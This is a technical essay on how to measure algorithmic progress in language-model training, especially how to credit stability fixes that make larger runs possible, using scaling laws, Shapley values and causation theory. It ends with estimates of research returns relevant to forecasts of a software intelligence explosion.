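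The function also depends on the old method chosen for the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains mixture-of-experts models with more compute each year. Compared with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one token at a time and were common before the transformer, the gain from these models grows by about 63 percent a year. Compared with transformers without experts, which use the attention-based design found in most current language models, the gain stays constant at 2, even though the developer's models are the same in both comparisons.

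As noted earlier, f has no finite value for results better than the old method can reach. If the old method diverges, its final loss may be so bad that the new method beats it within a few hundred steps. That would make f enormous, but most researchers would discard the run and report nothing. A stability fix is therefore easiest to measure at scales where the old method still works and the fix matters least. At larger scales, f is meaningful only if the researcher specifies a workaround for the old method, such as restarts or a smaller model.

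### Regressions over published models

Ho and colleagues estimated progress from models that other people had already trained. They started from a scaling law of the kind used earlier and multiplied model size and text by factors that grow with the year of publication, Y:

L = A/(N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B/(D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β.

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. A model from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters and more text than it has. Their preferred version leaves out the constant term for the loss that no model can remove, because they could not estimate it well from their data.

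"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" fitted its formula to about 231 language models and found that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This rate implies that algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute itself grew about a million-fold over the same period.

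This analysis included only models whose loss, size and amount of training text were all available. Those figures are rarely available for a run that diverged and was abandoned. When a paper reported ten or more models, Ho and colleagues also gave priority to those with the lowest loss, which would tend to exclude an unstable baseline.

The formula also leaves out restarts. It uses the size of the finished model and the text it was trained on, but not the training steps that the developer discarded. If a fix prevents restarts that would have wasted a sixth of the budget, the published size, text and loss can be the same with and without it.

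If the fix permits a larger model, the regression attributes the improvement to size, as the scaling law did in the imagined case from the first section, and none of it to yearly progress in algorithms. The estimated rate of progress can rise only if the fix lowers loss at the same size and with the same text, for example by allowing a higher learning rate. Even then, the fix contributes to a trend shared by all models, so its effect cannot be measured separately. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no reliable figure for individual innovations.

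This way of counting has a large effect on how credit for famous models is divided. Ho and colleagues compare GPT-3 with a 2018 transformer and attribute about 93 percent of the improvement to more parameters and text, and about 7 percent to using them more efficiently. If GPT-3 needed a stability fix that the earlier model lacked, the 93 percent includes most or all of that fix's contribution.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7, but adds that this may be too low if the design was also "a convenient vehicle through which to productively channel compute". The same reservation applies even more strongly to a stability fix. The transformer at least lowers the loss at a given size, whereas a fix that only makes larger training runs possible would get no credit.

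Collecting more models of the same kind would not solve this. The 2024 analysis extended a method that *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) had applied to image classifiers. An online discussion of that earlier work, *revisiting algorithmic progress*, includes a suggestion to add models trained with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year. For a stability fix, the most informative addition would be a very large model trained without it, but if that training run failed, there is no final loss to add.

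### Selection bias and the spread of estimates

The regression also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what can happen if they don't. To keep the algebra simple, he considers only the amount of text, so that

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε,

where ε measures how far a developer's algorithms are ahead of the average for that year. The yearly rate of algorithmic progress is β_year/β. The researcher knows D and Y but not ε.

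Suppose the developers with the best algorithms also use the most text. Their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to the text, so it overestimates β and underestimates algorithmic progress. The bias is reversed if developers with good algorithms use less text because they don't need as much to stay ahead. Whitfill finds both patterns plausible.

Whitfill simulated the effect using the years and dataset sizes that Ho and colleagues collected. With true progress set at 45 percent a year, the regression estimated 16.5 percent when the correlation between ε and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed algorithms vary between developers.

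Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. They obtained a β of 0.04, while Whitfill cites controlled experiments that put it at about 0.37. Since β is the denominator of the rate, his first-pass estimate is that their figure is about nine times too high. The same reasoning gives a factor of seven with the exponent of 0.28 in the scaling law used here. Ho and colleagues, however, attributed their low exponent to the range of model scales in their data, and Whitfill agrees that the results could differ for many reasons.

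Whitfill doesn't discuss stability fixes, but they are a plausible source of the positive correlation. A developer with a good fix can train at a higher learning rate, which improves its algorithms in the ordinary sense, and can also risk a larger run. This effect alone would make the regression underestimate the contribution of algorithms. The factor of nine suggests that something else in the data biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and nobody has separated the two effects.

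As a remedy, Whitfill suggests experiments that assign algorithms or compute at random. For a fix that makes larger training runs possible, such an experiment would sometimes have to train without the fix on a very large compute budget, and almost nobody can afford that comparison.

Other estimates based on published models share many of these weaknesses. The pretraining estimates collected in the Epoch AI explainer, with their error ranges, run from about 1.1 to 300 times less compute per year for the same capability. Its author, who helped write the 2024 paper, calls Whitfill's critique potentially devastating. His best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He suspects that much of that progress comes from better data. That much uncertainty would hide a stability fix worth a factor of 1.2, or even 1.9.

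### Ablations on small models

An ablation removes or replaces one component of a model and measures the difference. Because the same researchers train both versions, developers' choices about compute can't distort the comparison. But researchers usually have to use small models, which may have little instability for a fix to prevent.

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions reached. At that loss, a model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of only 0.5 percent, so the comparison covers an early stage of learning.

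The largest gain came from moving the normalization step. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalizes the signal after each block has added its output. Most recent models use pre-norm, which normalizes only the input to each block and leaves the main signal alone. Researchers generally consider pre-norm more stable, so of the architectural changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, this switch is the closest to a stability fix. It gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1.87, compared with 1.44 for a newer way of encoding the order of tokens and 1.17 for switching to SwiGLU.

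The figure of 1.87 is the gain from pre-norm after retuning, at a model size where post-norm still trains. The gain could be far larger in a model so large that post-norm diverges or needs a much lower learning rate.

Even at small scale, the measured gain from a change depends on the rest of the training setup. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer that reversed four changes together: the normalization, the token-order encoding, SwiGLU and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a factor of 3.55 between the retro and modern versions. The measured factor was 1.33 using curves fitted across model sizes, or 2.7 using individual training runs. By the 1.33 estimate, all four changes together produced a smaller gain than pre-norm alone had seemed to produce.

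Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Similarly, post-norm may do badly in an otherwise modern transformer partly because the other components were chosen to work with pre-norm. The ablation would then overstate how much developers gained when they first adopted pre-norm.

Their comparison of optimizers shows how an ablation can avoid a stability problem. In their tests, AdamW needed 1.67 times less compute than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer. To get SGD to do this well, they used settings recommended by earlier research, including a small batch of 64 sequences. They found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 sequences. Since their sequences had 128 tokens, that limit is about 16,000 tokens, compared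 with the 67 million in each Kimi K2 batch. If the difficulty persists in larger models, AdamW's compute advantage is far greater than 1.67 times for a developer who needs large batches to keep thousands of chips busy.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on somewhat larger models. Josephson, whose combined gain of 3.5 appeared earlier, is a coauthor. The paper distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, whose benefits come mainly with large amounts of compute. It places layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, in the first group. It derives a gain of 1.67 from the paper that introduced layer normalization, where an LSTM using the method needed about 60 percent of the usual training steps. In the 2025 paper's own experiments, the gain was 1.84 for a model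 of about 50 million parameters and 1.42 for one of about 110 million.

Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but extrapolating from them would suggest that layer normalization matters less as models grow. That could be badly wrong for a component that also affects stability, because the gain from it can shrink smoothly with size until models no longer train without it.

The scoring rule can also hide a stability failure. Sanderson and colleagues normally take the baseline's loss after 50,000 steps and count how many steps the other version needs to match it. If that version never does, they take its lowest loss and count how many steps the baseline needed to reach it. This is reasonable for a method that is merely worse, but not for one that keeps pace with the baseline for 30,000 steps and then diverges. An unstable version like this reaches its lowest loss just before it diverges,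 when the two are still level, so it scores 1.0 despite the failure.

If the unstable version is the baseline instead, the target is its final loss after diverging. The stable version might pass that loss after 500 steps, for a gain of 100. The same two runs can therefore give a gain of 1 or 100, depending on which is the baseline. The losses that Sanderson and colleagues report show no sign of divergence, so this problem doesn't affect their results, but it would affect anyone who applied the method to a stability fix.

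Small-scale tests can also make a useful method look harmful. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* says that techniques used to train larger models often perform worse than older ones when scaled down, and gives this as one reason for not running new small-scale experiments. Sanderson and colleagues saw a similar effect with two ways of simplifying attention, which made their smaller model less efficient but barely affected the larger one.

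Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out some benefits. They write that some of the changes they tested, including the newer form of normalization and the learning-rate schedules, save little compute but "materially improve stability, convergence reliability, and trainability". They recommend assessing progress on several dimensions, including stability and efficiency. Under that approach, an enabling fix counts as progress even if its compute-equivalent gain is close to 1.

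### Gains that grow with scale

The ablations account for less than a factor of 10 of the 22,000-fold progress that Ho and colleagues had estimated. To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each compute budget, C. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for modern transformers. The efficiency gain from switching to transformers therefore grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in that compute. The measured gain was a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4.

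Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute budget of 2023, the total gain over LSTMs comes to 3,360:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes treated as independent of scale | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two rows depend on scale and together make up 88 percent of the gain. The shares are logarithmic because the factors multiply.

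The total is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction. With the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With the curve's other coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

Some sources cite larger figures from an earlier version of the paper. The Epoch AI explainer gives a gain of more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP, and Forethought, a research organization, has also relied on the earlier results. The Epoch AI figure is higher than 3,360 partly because it is for a larger compute budget.

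Pre-norm is in the last row of the table, for changes whose value is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues put it there because the retro transformer, which uses post-norm, improved with compute almost as fast as the modern one (exponents of 0.089 and 0.093). This is good evidence that pre-norm does not steadily become more valuable between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, but it provides little information about a method that works well up to some size and then fails. A curve fitted to the successful small runs would extend smoothly past that size and give a loss for models that nobody could train.

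### A cap on model size

An artificial example shows how such a limit affects the numbers. Suppose that without a certain fix, training always diverges for models with more than ten billion parameters. The fix removes this limit and changes nothing else. The loss follows the scaling law used earlier,

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, with C = 6ND.

For each compute budget, a developer with the fix chooses the model size that gives the lowest loss. A developer without it does the same but can't go above ten billion parameters, and has to use the rest of the budget to train on more text.

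| Compute (FLOP) | Loss with the cap | Loss without the cap | Gain from lifting the cap, f(C) | Extra compute the capped method needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²² | 2.031 | 2.031 | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| 6 × 10²³ | 1.946 | 1.929 | 1.5× | 2.0× |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.901 | 1.858 | 4.4× | about 1,650× |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.878 | 1.808 | 21× | no finite amount |

At 6 × 10²² FLOP, the best model size is 11.6 billion parameters, so a cap of ten billion hardly matters. At 6 × 10²⁴, the developer with the cap trains a ten-billion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens and reaches a loss of 1.901. The developer with the fix could reach the same loss with 4.4 times less compute. With the full budget, that developer does best by training a 93-billion-parameter model on about 11 trillion tokens, which reaches a loss of 1.858.

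The capped method would need about 1,650 times more compute to reach a loss of 1.858. A model with ten billion parameters can never get below 1.852, however much text it is trained on, and coming within 0.006 of that limit would take about 165,000 trillion tokens. If the developer with the fix has a budget above about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it can reach a loss below 1.852, which the capped method cannot match.

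These numbers are only an illustration. They lie far outside the range of the experiments the formula is based on, and the larger amounts of text do not exist. The hard cap also ignores workarounds such as restarts. Accounting for them would reduce all the gains in the table and might make the missing value finite.

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 regression, raised the underlying question in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*. To measure progress between 2020 and 2024, one could ask how much more compute 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 algorithms, or how much less 2024 algorithms would need to match 2020 algorithms. He observes that people often confuse the two questions, although the answers may differ, and that there is little experimental evidence on the size of the difference.

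In the capped example, the fourth and last columns differ by a factor of almost 400 at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fourth column gives f at the budget in that row, while the last gives f at the much larger budget the capped method would need to catch up. The columns would be identical if f were constant. But lifting the cap becomes more valuable as compute increases, so looking back from the new method's results gives a larger number than looking forward from the old method's.

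For a stability fix, the backward comparison produces enormous or infinite gains, which can support a claim that the fix was indispensable. The forward comparison has an answer whenever the old method produces a usable model, and it fits a developer who would be satisfied with the old performance for less compute. Neither comparison fits a developer who has a fixed compute budget and wants the best possible model.

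That developer would want to know how much performance improves at the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats this as a second way to define algorithmic progress, alongside the reduction in compute needed for a given capability. In the example, lifting the cap lowers the loss by 0.017 at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, by 0.043 at 6 × 10²⁴ and by 0.070 at 6 × 10²⁵. The improvement grows steadily but remains finite. However, a difference in loss is harder to interpret or to combine with other gains than a factor of compute. The definition also doesn't remove the noise in the data. Applied to real models, it gave estimates from 0.1 to 1.6 units per year on the paper's own capability scale, and there were too few suitable models to test whether progress depends on the amount of compute.

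Erdil and Besiroglu had already shown how sensitive the first definition can be to the chosen target. They examined a method, introduced by Hernandez and Brown in 2020, that sets a level of accuracy and tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. For image classifiers, the compute needed for 60 percent accuracy halved every 7.7 months. The halving time was 5.4 months at 84 percent and 0.67 months at 88 percent, which would mean about a 250,000-fold reduction in a year. They explain that early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match the best recent ones. In the capped example, a target loss of 2.03 would make the fix look worthless, and any target below 1.852 would give it an infinite value.

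A cap in the reference method can also make a single invention look like years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a developer who discovered the fix at the start would take about five years to go from 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's algorithms would appear to improve by about 86 percent a year when measured against the capped method, with the gain rising from 1 to 21. They would show no improvement when measured against the method with the fix, because only the compute budget grew after the initial discovery.

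## How to divide the credit between a fix and the scaling it permits

Suppose a developer increases its training budget from 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and adopts a stability fix at some point along the way. As in the capped example above, models with more than ten billion parameters always diverge without the fix. The scaling law then gives these losses:

| | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
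| Without the fix | 2.031 | 1.901 |
| With the fix | 2.031 | 1.858 |

The loss falls by 0.173 in total. People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about whether to credit compute, the fix, or both.

### Giving compute all the credit

The view that a fix only removes an obstacle relies on judging a method by how it changes the loss when compute is held constant. When the developer adds the fix at 6 × 10²² FLOP, the loss stays at 2.031. It falls only when the compute budget grows, so by this standard the improvement must come from compute.

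But the developer could apply the same rule at the larger budget. At 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the fix lowers the loss from 1.901 to 1.858 with compute held constant, a compute-equivalent gain of 4.4. To get an answer of zero there too, one must also hold the model's size constant and consider only runs that finish. Without the fix, though, the 93-billion-parameter model that reaches 1.858 would never finish training, so this method assumes the stability that the fix provides.

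One can also apply the rule to compute, by holding the method constant and changing the budget. If the old method could do nothing useful with a larger budget, extra compute would earn no credit either. Since the fix and the compute each add nothing without the other, the rule then credits neither with the improvement they produce together.

Compute alone lowers the loss by 0.130, or 75 percent of the total, which is a good reason to give it most of the credit here. The remaining 0.043 appears only when the developer has both the extra compute and the fix. An input's cost doesn't determine its contribution, since something cheap can make a large difference. Compute therefore doesn't earn extra credit for costing money in every run, even though developers can often copy a published fix for little.

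### Giving the fix all the credit

On the opposite view, a change deserves credit for whatever would be lost without it. Without the fix there would be no 93-billion-parameter model, so on this view the fix deserves credit for that model's whole advantage over the one the developer started with.

Crediting the fix with the full 0.173 reduction in loss ignores the best workaround, which is to train a ten-billion-parameter model on more text. Compared with that model, the fix reduces loss by 0.043.

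Even if there were no workaround, everything else the run needed would deserve as much credit as the fix. The compute, the text and the electricity were all necessary, and if each gets credit for the whole improvement, the credits add up to several times the total. The example has a milder form of this overcounting. Removing the extra budget from the finished result loses a factor of 100, and removing the fix loses a factor of 4.4. Together these multiply to about 440, although the developer gained only a factor of 100. In *Screening Is Enough*, one model needed two normalizations to train at a very high learning rate, so each would get full credit for the successful run.

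Gundlach and colleagues found this excess when they measured components one at a time. The separate gains multiplied to a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency advantage for their modern transformer over an LSTM, but they measured a 7.9-fold advantage.

Someone who credits the fix with everything can reply that these credits were never meant to be shares. If a safe has two locks and two people hold one key each, either key is worth the full contents to a person who already has the other. A developer that already has a large budget rightly reasons the same way about a fix. But it is then estimating how much it would lose if it had to use its best alternative to the fix, and such estimates for different inputs can't be added together.

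### Causing an improvement and permitting it

When one event stops another that would have stopped a third, philosophers call it double prevention, and they disagree about whether it is causation. Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, imagines Suzy flying a bomber on a wartime mission while Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles from Suzy, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. She notices nothing and bombs the target as planned. A stability fix is similar to Billy's action because it prevents a divergence that would have prevented a low loss.

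Hall's informal polling suggested that people's intuitions about whether Billy caused the bombing vary a great deal. He explains this by saying that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. The bombing depended on Billy's shot because it would not have happened if he had not fired. Suzy's flight produced the bombing because a continuous chain of events led from one to the other, and no such chain ran from Billy's shot. Similarly, the weight updates produce the low loss, which depends on the fix. Those who credit compute and those who credit the fix may each be right about a different relation.

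The comparison is inexact because Billy never touched Suzy's plane, whereas QK normalization is part of every calculation of the attention logits. One could therefore argue that QK normalization helps produce the result. QK-Clip is closer to Billy's case, at least in Kimi K2, where it changed no weights during roughly the last 160,000 steps.

Dependence is also an odd basis for credit. Hall adds a bomb under the enemy pilot's seat that would have gone off seconds after Billy fired. Billy does exactly what he did before, but the mission no longer depends on him. Similarly, a fix that does the same work in an identical run can lose credit because another team had a rival fix ready. Hall also points out that if dependence is always enough for causation, the causes of his typing include a meteorite's failure to hit his house.

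Some double preventions seem to be clear cases of causation. In an example Jonathan Schaffer published in 2000, pulling a gun's trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring, and the spring then drives the striker into the cartridge. Pulling the trigger only removes an obstacle, but few people would deny that it causes the shot.

Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, proposes that interrupting an obstruction already in effect is causation, while blocking a threat before it takes effect is not. On this view, moving the catch counts as causation because the catch was already holding back the spring, but stopping the enemy pilot does not, because the pilot had not yet begun to interfere with Suzy.

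If this is right, the same fix could either block a threat or remove an existing obstacle, depending on when it arrives. In a run that has the fix from the first step, the divergence never begins, so the fix only blocks a threat. But suppose every run above ten billion parameters had failed for two years before someone invented the fix. Instability would already have been holding developers back, and the fix would have released them, much as the trigger releases the spring. That may be why a fix looks like a breakthrough when it first appears and like ordinary good practice a few years later.

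Hall regards production as more central than dependence, but he keeps dependence partly because of its role in explanation and decisions. Neither notion determines how much of an improvement to credit to the fix, so assigning it a tenth or a half requires a further rule.

### Averaging over the order of adoption

The argument for sharing the credit is that the value of each change depends on whether the other is already in place. In the example, the fix is worth nothing if the developer adopts it before scaling up and a factor of 4.4 if adopted afterwards, though the final model is the same either way. If the order is accidental, it should not affect a fair division, so it makes sense to average each change's value over the possible orders.

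The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the credit by giving each factor its average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Erdil and Besiroglu used it to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data, because their formula was nonlinear and its coefficients could not be read directly as shares.

To apply it here, we can measure each result by how much compute a developer with the fix would need to match it, as a multiple of the starting budget. The starting point is 1× and the final result is 100×. Scaling without the fix reaches 1.901, which a developer with the fix could match with 4.4 times less compute, so it counts as about 22.5×. The fix without scaling counts as about 1×.

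| Order | Contribution of scaling | Contribution of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling first, then the fix | 22.5× | 4.4× |
| The fix first, then scaling | 100× | 1× |
| Shapley value | 47× | 2.1× |

Because these gains multiply, we average them with the geometric mean, which is the same as averaging their logarithms. The average gain is √(22.5 × 100), or about 47, for scaling and √(4.4 × 1), or about 2.1, for the fix. The two averages multiply to 100, as they should. On a logarithmic scale, scaling gets 84 percent of the credit and the fix gets 16 percent.

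If scaling achieved nothing without the fix, whichever of the two was added first would be credited with 1× and whichever was added second with 100×. Averaged over both orders, scaling and the fix would get 10× each. Similarly, if Muon had a 1.9× advantage over AdamW but could not have trained Kimi K2 without QK-Clip, Muon and QK-Clip would each get about 1.4×.

The obvious objection is that the fix and the scaling happened in only one order. If a company had the fix years before it could afford a large run, it never faced the cap, so half of the calculation describes events that never happened. Treating the two orders as equally likely is also arbitrary, since companies know when chips will arrive but not when a fix will be invented.

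Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the method in 1953, proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing, two factors that always make the same difference get equal shares, and a factor's share of two outcomes added together is the sum of its shares of each. These conditions are attractive for dividing credit, but accepting them is a choice, and no training run could show that they are the correct ones.

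Another reasonable rule divides the credit differently. When Gundlach and colleagues found that the product of their separate gains exceeded the total, they reduced each gain so that it kept its proportion of the total on a logarithmic scale. In our example, the developer would lose a factor of 100 by removing scaling and a factor of 4.4 by removing the fix. Applying the rule to those losses credits scaling with about 32× and the fix with about 3.1×. Applying it instead to what each change achieves alone, 22.5× for scaling and 1× for the fix, gives the fix no credit.

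### What the Shapley value takes as given

The calculation needs a result for every combination of factors, including those that nobody has tried. In some fields researchers can go back and try them. Ho and colleagues describe one such experiment, on programs that test whether a logical formula can be made true. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 programs on 1999 hardware, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so better software and better hardware helped about equally.

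For a stability fix, the equivalent of running old software on new hardware is a full-size run without the fix, which hardly anyone will pay for. Ho and colleagues had to estimate the results of such missing runs with their fitted formula. Using Shapley values, they attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in language models to compute and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. One of the missing runs was a model of GPT-3's size trained with 2018 methods. If that model would have diverged, compute's share is too high, for the reason given earlier. Experiments could settle this in principle.

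Other inputs to the calculation are matters of choice, including the unit. When the developer's gains are measured in loss, the fix contributes 0.043 in one order and nothing in the other, for an average of 0.0215, or 12 percent of the total instead of 16. The share rises to about 31 percent if gains are measured by the compute the capped method would need, because it would have to use some 1,650 times more than 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match the final model.

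The unit matters in real estimates too. Ho and colleagues calculated their shares from perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. They credit scaling with 81 percent of the improvement from a simple recurrent network of 2012 to GPT-3. Their rougher estimate on a logarithmic scale, which uses the million-fold growth in compute and the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms mentioned earlier, gives compute only about 58 percent. The two estimates cover slightly different periods, but a reader's idea of how much algorithms mattered could still depend on which figure they saw.

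The split also depends on what counts as a single factor. Suppose the hundredfold budget needed both new chips and a new power station, and neither was any use without the other. Three factors can be added in six orders, and the fix makes a difference only in the two where it comes last. Its share therefore falls from 2.1× to 1.6×, and the chips and the power station get 7.8× each, even though the training run is the same. If the fix were strictly necessary too, each of the three would get 4.6×, whereas the fix got 10× when the chips and the power station counted as one factor.

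Finally, the answer depends on the period under study. With the same starting budget and the same fix, the shares change with the budget at the end:

| Final budget (FLOP) | Scaling alone | Both together | Shapley value of scaling | Shapley value of the fix | Fix's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 6.7× | 10× | 8.2× | 1.2× | 9% |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 22.5× | 100× | 47× | 2.1× | 16% |
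| 6 × 10²⁵ | 48× | 1,000× | 218× | 4.6× | 22% |

The fix becomes more important with each row, although nobody has improved it. A historian writing later would therefore give the inventor more credit than one writing earlier, only because compute budgets kept growing.

### Fixes that lead developers to buy more compute

So far the budget has grown for reasons that have nothing to do with the fix. But a developer may decide to pay for a large run because the fix makes it less likely to fail. Economists have studied a similar effect in factories. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, analyzed production that consists of many tasks, any one of which can ruin the product. He named the theory after the component whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, even though thousands of other parts were working. In his model, expected output is

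E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

where k is the amount of capital, α sets how strongly output responds to capital, n is the number of tasks and B is a constant. Each q is the fraction of the product's value that survives a task on average. With ten tasks and a q of 0.95 for each, about 60 percent of the value survives.

Better work on one task adds more output, in absolute terms, when the other tasks go well and more capital is at stake. The inputs are therefore complements, but that alone doesn't make credit hard to divide. Raising one task's q from 0.95 to 1 multiplies output by about 1.05 at any level of capital, so the order of the changes doesn't matter on a logarithmic scale. The same would hold for a fix that raised the chance of finishing from 75 to 100 percent at every budget. Credit is harder to divide in the capped example because the factor grows with compute.

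Capital complicates even the simple case. Kremer notes that skilled workers waste less capital through mistakes, so firms do best to give them more of it. Suppose α is 0.5 and a fix doubles the fraction of value that survives training, from 0.5 to 1. With the same capital, output doubles. But each unit of capital now earns twice as much, so if the price of capital has not changed, the developer does best to use four times as much. Output then rises to four times its original level.

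Growth accounting is the usual method for dividing such a rise. It credits capital with the growth that the extra capital would explain and productivity with the rest. Here, four times the capital explains a factor of 4^0.5, or 2, and productivity gets the other factor of 2. But the fix was the only outside change, and the developer would not have bought the extra capital without it. *Growth Accounting* (Hulten, 2009) describes how the field moved from this simple division toward a fuller account in which capital and productivity affect each other.

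For AI training, this means a fix could deserve credit for some of the growth in compute, which the calculations above leave out. It is hard to say how much, because companies have also spent more as chips improved and investors were willing to pay, and they might have made the same purchases without any particular fix. The O-ring model also exaggerates the danger of a single weakness. Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers cannot replace one good one, but a developer can often make up for poor stability by restarting from checkpoints and using extra compute.

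### Matching the measure to the purpose

An explanation of how a particular model came about should follow the order of events. If the developer scaled up, hit the cap and then adopted the fix, the gain was 22.5× before the fix and a further 4.4× after it. If the developer had the fix all along, there is no such sequence to report, and it is more informative to say that the large run relied on the fix and to estimate what a run without it would have achieved. A Shapley value is useful for summarizing many changes over a long period, when the order is unclear or several changes arrived together. It should be reported with the unit, the period and the list of factors, since each can change the result.

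A laboratory choosing between research projects needs to know how much the fix would add at its expected budget, compared with its best workaround, rather than the fix's share of the credit. A laboratory planning a run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would value the fix at a factor of 4.4, more than twice its Shapley value. If the run cost $100 million and the laboratory would accept a loss of 1.901, the fix would save it about $77 million. A laboratory that expected to stay at 6 × 10²² FLOP should spend nothing on it. When two fixes work only together, the laboratory should judge them as one project, because valuing each on the assumption that the other will succeed would count the same benefit twice.

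To forecast how much a fix will contribute, a forecaster has to estimate how performance changes with compute both with and without it, then combine those curves with a separate forecast of compute. If the fix itself encourages developers to spend more, the compute forecast has to include that increase. Using the Shapley value of 2.1× as the fix's contribution to algorithmic progress would give wrong forecasts because the contribution depends on compute. The fix does nothing for developers whose budgets stay at 6 × 10²² FLOP, but for a developer with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP it is worth a factor of 21, ten times the Shapley value.

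## What enabling fixes imply for the returns to automated AI research

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on how much software improved in the past as research effort grew. But developers also had more compute every year, and some of the improvement came from stability fixes that helped only because training runs kept getting larger. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might not be able to repeat that part of the improvement.

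### The threshold of r = 1

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines such an explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating through software alone, on a fixed amount of hardware. In its toy model, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half. If each further doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings keep getting shorter, and an unlimited number would fit into eight months. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

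The returns to research, r, measure how quickly improvements get harder to find. If cumulative research effort grows by a factor of R and software efficiency by a factor of E, then

r = ln E / ln R.

With r = 1, doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency. The next doubling then needs twice as much effort, but once AI systems do all the research, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so it takes just as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

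Eth and Davidson work through two cases in which the first doubling takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better within a year. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Physical limits would eventually stop the acceleration, but how far away they are is very uncertain.

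### Current estimates of r

Most estimates use a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which efficiency, A, improves at a rate proportional to F^λ × A^(1−β). F is current research effort, λ reflects how well effort adds up when many people work at once, and β reflects how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. In this model, r is λ/β. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, so it can be estimated from those two rates alone.

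Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this shortcut to OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Each year, the company's compute spending grew by a factor of about 3.7 and its staff by a factor of 2.3, while the efficiency of training language models grew by a factor of 3. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, which makes r about 0.96. They warn that OpenAI also uses ideas from outside the company. If research effort in the whole field grew more slowly than at OpenAI, the true r is higher.

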